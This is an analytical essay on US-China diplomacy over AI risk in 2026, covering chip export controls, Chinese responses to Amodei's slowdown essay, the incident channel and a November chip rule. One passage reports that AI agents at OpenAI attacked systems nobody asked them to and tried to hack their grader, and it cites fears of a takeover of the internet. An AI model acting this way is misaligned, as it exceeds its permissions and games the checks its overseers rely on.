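The H200 decision also came between the two summits, but its direct effect on Beijing's willingness to negotiate is hard to find. Beijing responded by blocking the chips, and no Chinese official is known to have connected the decision with AI risk. For the next four months, the two governments announced no move towards talks.

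Looser chip sales may have helped indirectly, as part of a wider American effort to keep the trade truce intact. By July BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The article also reports that the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A large new restriction that spring could have endangered the summit, and with it the chance for an AI agreement. This would support a modest version of the hardening claim, in which restraint on chips keeps meetings possible but doesn't change what Beijing will accept at them.

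The pressure claim can explain the spring of 2026 better than any earlier episode. An American model frightened people in China, Chinese engineers lost hope of matching it, and the Chinese government agreed to talk. McGuire's argument depends on both the fear and the lost hope. He opposed the H200 sales, and would count the lack of deliveries as pressure that Beijing had kept on itself.

One difficulty with this reading is that it is unclear how wide the gap was or how much of it the controls had caused. CSIS put the American lead at "mere months", and *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the gap had closed substantially in recent years. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese laboratories were short of money as well as chips, with OpenAI valued at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

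Beijing also acted as though it still hoped to catch up. When it was offered several hundred thousand chips far better than the H20, it told companies to do without them for the sake of its own industry. The shortage did lead it to change its policy in July, but it responded by letting in more chips and offered nothing new on AI risk.

The third difficulty is that there is no public sign that Beijing sought limits on American models, as a government afraid of an American lead should have done. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. The Chinese scholars whose views aisafetychina collected mostly wanted ways to report incidents, compare tests and communicate in a crisis. Those requests fit a fear of hackers and accidents, which Beijing would have had reason to feel whichever country was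 ahead.

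## How Beijing answered a safety proposal that included chip restrictions

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China. According to the hardening claim, Chinese officials will treat American safety proposals as attempts to hold China back. Amodei openly said he wanted to slow China's progress, so some suspicion was certain whatever Beijing thought about AI risk. The replies are more useful for showing what Chinese officials and writers objected to.

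### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident at OpenAI that alarmed him, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

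He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models, and he proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they complied.

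China limits how far the second step can go. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he thought, those projects could pull ahead and would then take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, or give Beijing the means to dominate democracies militarily.

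Amodei therefore wanted to extend America's lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop the theft of model weights and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. He believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

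The chip restrictions determine how long the slowdown can last. Amodei thought that one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. McGuire had put the American lead at about eight months that spring. Under Amodei's rule, that lead would allow American companies to slow by eight months at most, 4 to 16 months less than he wanted. In an earlier paper, Anthropic had estimated that tighter controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, almost exactly the time Amodei hoped to gain.

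From Beijing's perspective, the proposal would slow China's progress to allow for safety work in the United States. China would benefit from that work too, since an American model that escaped control could hurt it. But China would enter any global negotiation further behind than it was in September. Amodei wrote that the three steps need not come strictly in order, however, so he was not insisting that China be weakened before talks began.

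McGuire wants a large lead because it would make Beijing want a deal, while Amodei, in the passages his critics quote, wants one because it would let American companies slow down safely. Anthropic's earlier paper is closer to McGuire's argument, because it also says a large lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

### Which ministry said what

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, gave the official reply at a regular press briefing on 14 September. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to several American executives who had called for a slowdown. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb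 China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, says a journalist had asked Guo about Amodei's essay. Guo does not name Amodei or mention chips in either account.

Stan reported a harsher response, that China's Commerce Ministry had called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. This is probably a mistake. The ministry had used almost the same words about a different matter on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry calls that accusation "another proof" of hegemony, and the phrase in the Chinese original, the Commerce Ministry's *US AI Distillation Accusations Pursue Technological Hegemony*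 (2026), could be translated either way. Stan took the quotation from a Global Times report on the essay, and that report may have included the earlier statement as background.

The mix-up led Stan to conclude that a Chinese ministry had treated an executive's blog post as White House policy. If the remark dates from 9 September, the only ministry known to have answered the essay did so in two general sentences. In its statement, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power, but it also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" in the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed on in May. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies under the pretext of stopping distillation, but it did not threaten to stay away from the talks.

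### The replies in the Chinese press

Global Times went much further than either ministry. Its Chinese commentary, which Beijing Daily reposted as *Targeting China's AI* (2026), calls Amodei's plan a "Cold War script" for AI. It says Washington would first choke China's technology to open a gap, then seek conditional talks on slowing down together. The commentary accepts that AI brings real dangers, including loss of control, but says Amodei's true aim was to protect an American monopoly and keep China out of global AI governance. It also ties the plan to Pax Silica, an American initiative that leaves China out.

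The Associated Press called this piece an editorial, while Stan described it as a commentary that circulated on the messaging service WeChat. Either way, a piece in a state-run newspaper is weaker evidence of government policy than a spokesperson's answer.

Global Times' English report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), relied on three specialists. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing AI would require cooperation with China while also wanting restrictions that would slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said that Anthropic was protecting itself from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought that AI companies raise their value by presenting the technology as decisive for national security. Liu added that people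 should take the long-term risks seriously.

Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, argued more narrowly that calls for safety and calls for advantage had become hard to tell apart. This criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a Chinese official who fully believed the warnings about runaway agents would still have to guess how much of the plan was about safety and how much was about keeping China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, told the Associated Press that if Washington wants China's cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI while denying it the most advanced computing power, Beijing will ask what that cooperation would involve in practice.

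Xiang and Global Times described the essay's main point accurately, because Amodei did ask for both cooperation and a wider American lead. Their claim that he had a commercial motive is plausible, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it fits poorly with what the company did next. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

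### Other reasons for the anger

Amodei's essay came out at the end of a tense week between Washington and Beijing. *The US Side Is Truly Anxious* (Hu Xijin, 2026), a column by a former editor of Global Times, lists grievances from before the essay appeared. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. The three agencies published their accusation about distillation the same day, and the deputy director of the CIA said that Chinese technology companies were legitimate targets for espionage. A report from the Center for a New American Security had also proposed that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China looked likely to build human-level AI first. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, which associated his essay with these statements.

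Amodei was also an unpopular messenger. Hu Dingkun (2026), in *Who Is the Real "Supervillain" of Global AI?*, a July column in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, had already criticised Anthropic for barring Chinese users and for reportedly hiding code in its programming tool to monitor them. Fudan University's neutrally worded summary of an earlier policy essay by Amodei noted that he wanted the United States and its allies to govern AI risk together while tightening chip controls, so Chinese readers who followed him already knew his position. The same proposal from a United Nations panel, or from an American company that sold its models in China, might have had a better reception, even with the chip restrictions.

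### How the containment argument changed after 2023

Beijing objected to technology restrictions in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and again in Lima a year later, but it did not call AI safety a pretext for them on either occasion.

By summer 2026, state media had moved from complaining about the restrictions to questioning the word "safety". Hu Dingkun argued that Washington was keeping its best models from other countries in the name of safety. The column's main example was a 12 June order that put US Commerce Department export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. In August, *The US Builds an AI Wall* (CCTV News, 2026), from the state broadcaster, called safety an excuse for hegemony and said Washington applied the risk label to any company that might become its equal. The Pentagon had put Unitree, a Chinese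 robot maker, on a list of companies linked to the military a week after Nvidia announced a joint robot design with the company.

This argument is easier to make in Chinese, because one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. An American may associate "AI safety" with runaway software and "national security" with Huawei, but a Chinese reader sees the same word in both phrases.

After Amodei's essay, some writers extended the suspicion to the slowdown itself. *Behind the US AI Slowdown Debate* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compared the plan to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host meant to have his guest killed. It argued that if China joined a common slowdown, American methods for testing models and monitoring computing power could become international rules that limited China's ability to catch up. If China refused, Washington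 would accuse it of rejecting responsibility for AI safety.

| Date | Speaker | Complaint | Treatment of AI risk in the same text or meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chinese government, in its Global AI Governance Initiative | Technological monopolies and coercive measures | Endorses risk testing and human control |
| November 2024 | Xi, in Lima | National security as a pretext for containment | Agrees to human control over nuclear use |
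| July 2026 | Hu Dingkun, in Science and Technology Daily | Safety as a banner for withholding models | Calls on both countries to manage the risks together |
| 9 September 2026 | Commerce Ministry | Hegemony and a monopoly on computing power | Offers talks on the risks |
| 13 September 2026 | Global Times, reposted by Beijing Daily | A slowdown plan as a Cold War script | Accepts loss of control as a common danger |
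| 17 September 2026 | Huxiu | A joint slowdown as a trap | Suspects that the companies want relief from their spending |

These texts are too few to show how common each view was, but the strongest claims came from newspapers and commentators. The ministries complained about hegemony and monopoly, and neither called AI safety a fraud.

The timing fits poorly with the claim that chip controls alone hardened Beijing's position. State media became more suspicious in the summer of 2026, when Washington was licensing stronger chips for China than at any time since 2023. If chip controls were the main source of the suspicion, it should have eased. But Washington had also restricted models, put Chinese companies on lists and threatened sanctions over distillation. The record therefore fits a broader claim better, that any technology restriction justified by security, not just chip controls, makes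 Chinese writers more suspicious of safety proposals.

Other governments had begun to use the argument too. That September, Pakistan warned the Security Council against denying technology in the name of safety. Pakistan belongs to China's new AI organisation, but it had its own reason to worry about being refused advanced AI, since the June order on Anthropic's models had covered all foreigners.

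### Three different objections

Chinese critics of the essay often combined three complaints that have different remedies. The first is about the chip controls and includes both the contradiction Xiang raised and Lee's question. Washington could address it by relaxing the controls or by leaving them out of safety proposals.

Some critics also object to limits on development as such. Guo hinted at this when he answered a question about slowing AI by calling for its development, and Beijing has claimed an equal right to develop AI since 2023. Few of the critics said outright that AI should advance as fast as possible, though. The objection in the Huxiu commentary was that a limit imposed now would keep China in second place. Selling China more chips would address that objection only if it let China catch up before the limit took effect. Otherwise, Washington would have to offer a limit that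 restrained the United States more than China, which Amodei's rule about the American lead excludes.

The third complaint is about who writes the rules. In Amodei's plan, companies in democracies agree on standards first and authoritarian governments come in later, so China would join a system that others had designed. In May, when H200 sales were already legal, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had objected to rules defined by Washington alone. Looser chip controls would not address this objection, but including China from the first meeting might.

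The claim that chip controls hardened Beijing's position applies most directly to the first complaint. The controls could also strengthen the other two, by making China's second place look like Washington's doing and by reducing trust in any standard Washington proposes. The September replies are consistent with this, but most of these critics would have had other objections even if Amodei had never mentioned chips.

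*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that some Chinese experts saw the same aim of containing China in Amodei's call to slow down and in US House Speaker Mike Johnson's refusal to accept a moratorium. Leaving chip restrictions out of a proposal will not change the minds of people who see both slowing down and speeding up as forms of containment.

### Evidence that Beijing had not refused

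Nobody with authority had made Beijing an offer, so the replies should not be treated as a refusal. Amodei runs a company, and the next day President Trump played down Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The exchange therefore does not belong on the scale of engagement. US and Chinese officials did meet for talks on AI about a week later.

Chinese officials also had their own reasons to worry about AI, and were not voicing concern to please an American audience. The Associated Press noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His ministry's idea of security includes foreign spying and political unrest, so his call is only partial evidence that he was worried about models escaping control. In a more general statement, the Commerce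 Ministry said the industry was at a stage when risks were appearing one after another.

Chinese scientists had gone further in March 2024, when they and Western researchers signed a statement on red lines that AI systems should not cross. They signed it at a meeting in Beijing, part of the series that began in 2023. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a Turing Award winner, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That addresses the process that worried Amodei most in 2026, and the Chinese signatories accepted it five months after the second round of chip controls. They could not commit their government, but prominent academics would probably not have signed such a statement in Beijing if the authorities had strongly objected.

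Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, disliked the AI race as much as many American supporters of a slowdown do, but still opposed leaving an American company in front. In a post on 13 September that spread widely (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*), he wrote that he expected AI to match his own specialised programming within a year, and called the competition between companies a "cruel arms race" that he had no choice but to join. He also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

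Scholars' proposals for talks, such as the incident reports and crisis contacts that several had favoured in May, were more cautious than the scientists' red lines. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University mostly mocked American anxiety in an interview for Suo (2026), *Former US Defence Official Hypes the "China AI Threat"*, but also said that China should address the security risks of open-source models through rules and cooperation. Even Hu Xijin, who wanted China to prepare for the worst from Washington, wrote that the two countries needed to communicate. These proposals would lead to technical discussions or a working mechanism at most. None of these scholars proposed that China accept a limit on its own AI development, the concession that matters most to both claims.

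### What public statements can show

Harsh commentary in Chinese newspapers is poor evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept, because the newspapers would probably print it whether or not Beijing was willing to bargain. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Global Times would publish such a commentary 95 per cent of the time if Beijing were unwilling to bargain and 85 per cent of the time if it were willing. An observer who had put the chance that Beijing was willing at 50 per cent would lower it only to about 47 per cent after reading the commentary.

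Beijing's response is even harder to interpret because Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September. If Beijing wanted an agreement, it might have let its newspapers attack American motives to win better terms, while its spokesperson kept the official reply vague to protect the meeting. It might also have done this without wanting an agreement, to avoid blame for failure. The Commerce Ministry's offer of talks is no more conclusive, since it was easy to repeat a promise that Xi had already made.

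Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accuses the executives of trying to protect their market dominance, but accepts that the world should discuss legitimate safety concerns. That concession is more informative than the accusation because it goes against the article's own argument. A newspaper preparing its readers for a refusal to talk would have had little reason to include it.

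Public rhetoric can also make it harder for Beijing to agree to the monitoring of computing power later, even if no one in the leadership believed the rhetoric when it appeared. If Chinese commentators keep describing such monitoring as a trap, officials who agree to it will have to explain why they accepted it.

The same article complains that American companies were calling for a slowdown while expanding their computing power and preparing new models. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on scenarios for advanced AI, suggests a way to meet that complaint. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would try to slow China down only if those negotiations failed, whereas Amodei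 would start with the restrictions. A pause would be a real sacrifice for the United States, so Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss as a trick, and their response would be much better evidence of their willingness to negotiate than their response to an essay. A pause would also give China time to catch up, which is why Amodei opposes it.

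## The incident channel and the new chip rule, September to November 2026

On 20 September 2026, eight days after Amodei's essay, the United States and China held their first official session on AI since Geneva, 28 months earlier. By the end of that week they had announced a regular AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, the furthest Beijing had gone with Washington on AI risk. The US had imposed no major new chip restriction for about a year before the announcement. BIS then tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

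### The New York talks

The AI session was part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced the results of its eighth round of trade consultations and called the exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI. That description leaves out the Geneva meeting, which Beijing had called a "first meeting" in 2024. The ministry may have been counting from the May 2026 agreement.

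Reuters had reported the plan for talks on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators were then claiming that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that more chip curbs would only speed up Chinese self-reliance. This is the pressure claim applied to Washington instead of Beijing. The commentators had an obvious interest in saying this, but they were right that the main proposal in New York was American. Washington suggested that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

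Beijing accepted the idea within days, in the same two weeks that its newspapers were attacking Amodei's plan as a Cold War script. Chinese officials evidently did not treat every American safety proposal as a trap, although this one came from a government and asked for no restrictions on chips or models.

### Two lists from one summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". The two governments instead published separate lists of results on 26 September. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its list through Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

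| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term it says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | An SI Dialogue on risks and benefits | An AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
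| Minerals | Continued work to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels" | No mention of rare earths; extends the results of the 2025 Kuala Lumpur trade talks |

On AI, the two governments' lists match more closely than the readouts from Woodside or Geneva did. Both promise the same two things in almost the same words, and the main difference is that Beijing's list does not use the name Trump had started using that month. Beijing therefore reached the level of a shared statement and promised to go on to the next level, a working mechanism. The Chinese list also said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

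An incident channel needs people and procedures at both ends. If a Chinese company's model escaped its operators and started breaking into foreign computers, the company would have to tell its government, officials in Beijing would have to judge whether the event was serious enough to report, and someone in Washington would have to receive the alert and know what to do with it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

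Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what Beijing wanted to settle next. In *What Will China and the US Discuss at the November AI Dialogue*, published in early October, it cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. It listed three possible subjects:

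- common standards for classifying AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report
- a wider framework for AI governance in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice

Chips are not on the list. In September the same account had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, but a few weeks later it wrote that both sides were willing and that a policy window had opened. Such an account does not formally speak for the government, but Beijing seems to have wanted the account's readers to expect results.

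Reporting an incident has a drawback for a government, because the alert reveals what its companies' models can do and how they fail. This is a small version of the monitoring problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. But each government would decide what to report, and the channel would not stop either country from building anything.

### Trade negotiators in charge

At the Geneva talks, a regional department of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw those talks partly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier dialogues on climate. In 2026, a vice-premier who also negotiates on tariffs and minerals took over as lead.

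This arrangement makes it easier for He Lifeng and Bessent to link AI incidents to trade, since each can in principle offer a concession on incidents for one on chips or rare earths without bringing in another delegation. The Commerce Ministry, which handles Beijing's complaints about export controls and did not take part in the Geneva talks, now announces the results. An official of He's rank can also commit the government to more than a department head can.

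There is no public sign that the two sides used the opportunity. Trade is in the fifth item of the Chinese list and AI is in the seventh, and neither is conditional on the other. The arrangement may simply reflect who in Washington cared about AI risk. Bessent had taken up the subject after the Mythos model alarmed American banks that spring, and He Lifeng was already his counterpart.

Chinese officials went into the summit complaining about the chip controls. If Xi asked Trump to loosen them, he did not succeed. Beijing's list contains no concession on chips, and Beijing would have had good reason to publish one. The nearest thing to relief was a two-month extension of the trade truce, to 10 January 2027, which presumably also kept the affiliates rule suspended. But Beijing had already made concessions on minerals in 2025 in return for this relief, and there is no sign that it agreed to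 the AI Dialogue in return for the extension.

Having trade negotiators handle AI risk also makes the AI talks vulnerable to trade disputes. If the truce collapsed over magnets or soybeans, the same officials would stop meeting, and the AI Dialogue might stop too. An observer could easily blame chip controls for that, even if the controls had played little part.

### Xi asks for human control and Trump refuses guardrails

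Under Biden, American officials had proposed safety measures and Chinese officials had doubted their motives. In Washington, Xi and Trump nearly reversed these positions. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

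Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set another limit after the summit. He welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. That limit rules out much of what Yuyuan Tantian listed under its third heading.

The reversal matters for both claims because Beijing accepted no limit on its own AI development that autumn, and it would be wrong to count this as a Chinese refusal when the American president did not want limits either. Xi also risked little by calling for human control in Washington. China had already endorsed it in its 2023 initiative, and Trump was unlikely to turn it into a binding proposal. The speech showed that Beijing liked to appear as the more responsible power, and perhaps that it was worried, but not what it would give up.

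The events of September fit the hardening claim's prediction about looser controls reasonably well. Beijing went further than before after a period in which Washington had licensed the H200 and mostly avoided new chip restrictions. Under the general form of the pressure claim, Beijing should have lost interest. However, the supply of American chips to China had barely grown. Washington had also proposed the incident system, and both presidents needed something to announce. Those two factors would probably have produced a dialogue even if the chip rules had stayed as they were in 2025.

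### What the November rule does

A Chinese company can train a model on advanced chips without importing them. It can rent time on servers in Malaysia, then send its data and receive the finished model over the internet. The older controls applied to shipments of chips, so they did not cover this arrangement. McGuire had named rented computing power as one of the routes that Washington should close.

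On 16 November BIS issued a 132-page rule to close it. Its stated aim is to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from using advanced American chips to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check who their customers are and who owns those customers, directly or indirectly. In the rule, BIS calls the chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", using Trump's new term.

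Whether the rule applies depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It covers customers from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports a threshold of 12 million in total processing performance for certain kinds of access, which is equivalent to 750 chips with a score of 16,000 each. A small business could still rent a few servers, but a laboratory could not rent enough to train a leading model.

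A second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert them.

Reports differ on when the rule applies. It "took effect immediately", according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson writes that companies with pending or continuing chip sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences. Sputnik's Chinese service, a Russian state media outlet, reports the same period for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds that BIS will review applications case by case. These accounts are compatible if the rule became law at once but gave existing business 90 days to comply. BIS could act this quickly because it issued an "interim final" rule, which lets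 an agency skip the usual public comment period.

Ninety days from 16 November is 14 February 2027, so Chinese companies could keep using much of their rented computing power through the Shenzhen meeting, the December summit in Miami and the end of the trade truce. For Beijing, the rule threatened a serious loss more than it imposed an immediate one, and it left time to bargain.

### Why the timing makes November a useful test

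BIS usually considered diplomacy when timing its rules. In 2023 officials worried that a rule published just before a summit might keep Xi away. This time events in the United States seem to have forced BIS to publish when it did. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

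Officials could not have written 132 pages in a week, so they must already have been preparing the rule. But if a scandal determined when it came out, the timing had little to do with Beijing's mood or a new AI model. In that case, the days that followed show Beijing's reaction to tighter controls more clearly than any earlier episode does.

The test still does not fully isolate the effect of chip controls, because chips were only one of several reasons Beijing had to be angry that week. On 21 October China's Commerce Ministry had already objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry also called the spying allegations connected with the Nvidia affair a smear. On the day BIS published the rule, a reporter asked the ministry whether an agreement on AI supply chains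 between Washington and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI and then said that the two sides remained in contact about the meeting, China News Service reported.

### How Beijing answered the rule

Two ministries responded on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said Washington had departed from the two presidents' consensus. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but also asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*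 (2026).

Both ministries accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, as Xi had in Lima. Neither mentioned the AI Dialogue or the incident channel, or described AI safety as a pretext. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, emphasised that the warning came only days before the summit, but the ministry did not threaten the summit.

Beijing had reacted faster and more harshly when Washington tightened controls earlier, restricting mineral exports one day after the chip rule of December 2024 and ten days after the affiliates rule of 2025. In November 2026 its first response was only a conditional threat. Beijing may have held back because the 90-day period let it wait to see how strictly BIS would issue licences. It also had a trade truce to protect and was about to host 20 other economies at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)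 summit in Shenzhen.

### The Shenzhen pledge

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm occasion. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The gesture returned Trump's welcome in Washington, so Xi may have planned it before the rule came out, but he could have dropped it to show displeasure.

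The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an important agreement on military AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing it in three ways:

| Bessent's wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision by an AI system, including a drone's choice of target |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Only major actions, but apparently throughout them |
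| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the decision to start a major operation |

The differences between the three versions are large. If a commander ordered an attack and thousands of drones then picked their own targets, that would comply with the third version but violate the first. All three cover more than the Lima statement, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they require less of the humans, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

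Beijing's account does not confirm the pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither that article nor Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report mentions military AI, although the longer report says Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It names Wang Yi, the top diplomat, and He Lifeng among the Chinese officials present, but nobody from the armed forces.

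Beijing's silence on the pledge does not amount to a denial, since at Lima it left several AI points out of its first readout and published them a few hours later. Bessent may also have applied Xi's general sentence about human control to weapons, perhaps encouraged by what Xi said at the meeting. By 28 November neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

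Both accounts support only that a meeting took place and that Xi repeated there what he had said in September. Beijing should get credit for no more than that until it confirms the pledge. If confirmed, the pledge would be a second shared statement on military AI, broader than the one from Lima, but it would still let both countries develop any model or weapon they liked.

### What three days can show

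Beijing faced the loss of its rented chips on Monday and apparently accepted a new pledge on Thursday. A supporter of the pressure claim could cite this timing, but the subject was already on the agenda, which weakens the argument. On 10 November, six days before the rule, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Chinese officials complained about the rule on trade and national security grounds, and there is no sign that they connected it with AI risk or offered anything on AI to have it withdrawn.

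McGuire's version of the claim doesn't predict a quick response, because the American lead would take many months to widen even if BIS enforced the rule strictly. Enforcement will depend partly on the governments of Malaysia and Singapore, both of which were looking into suspected diversion.

The hardening claim fits the events of these three days somewhat less well. If tighter controls quickly made Beijing unwilling to discuss AI risk, Xi could have left the subject out of the meeting or complained that Washington was using safety to hold China back. He did neither, and the Chinese readout doesn't record him mentioning chips. Officials may have raised them privately, though, and a readout meant to present the summit as a success would leave out a dispute.

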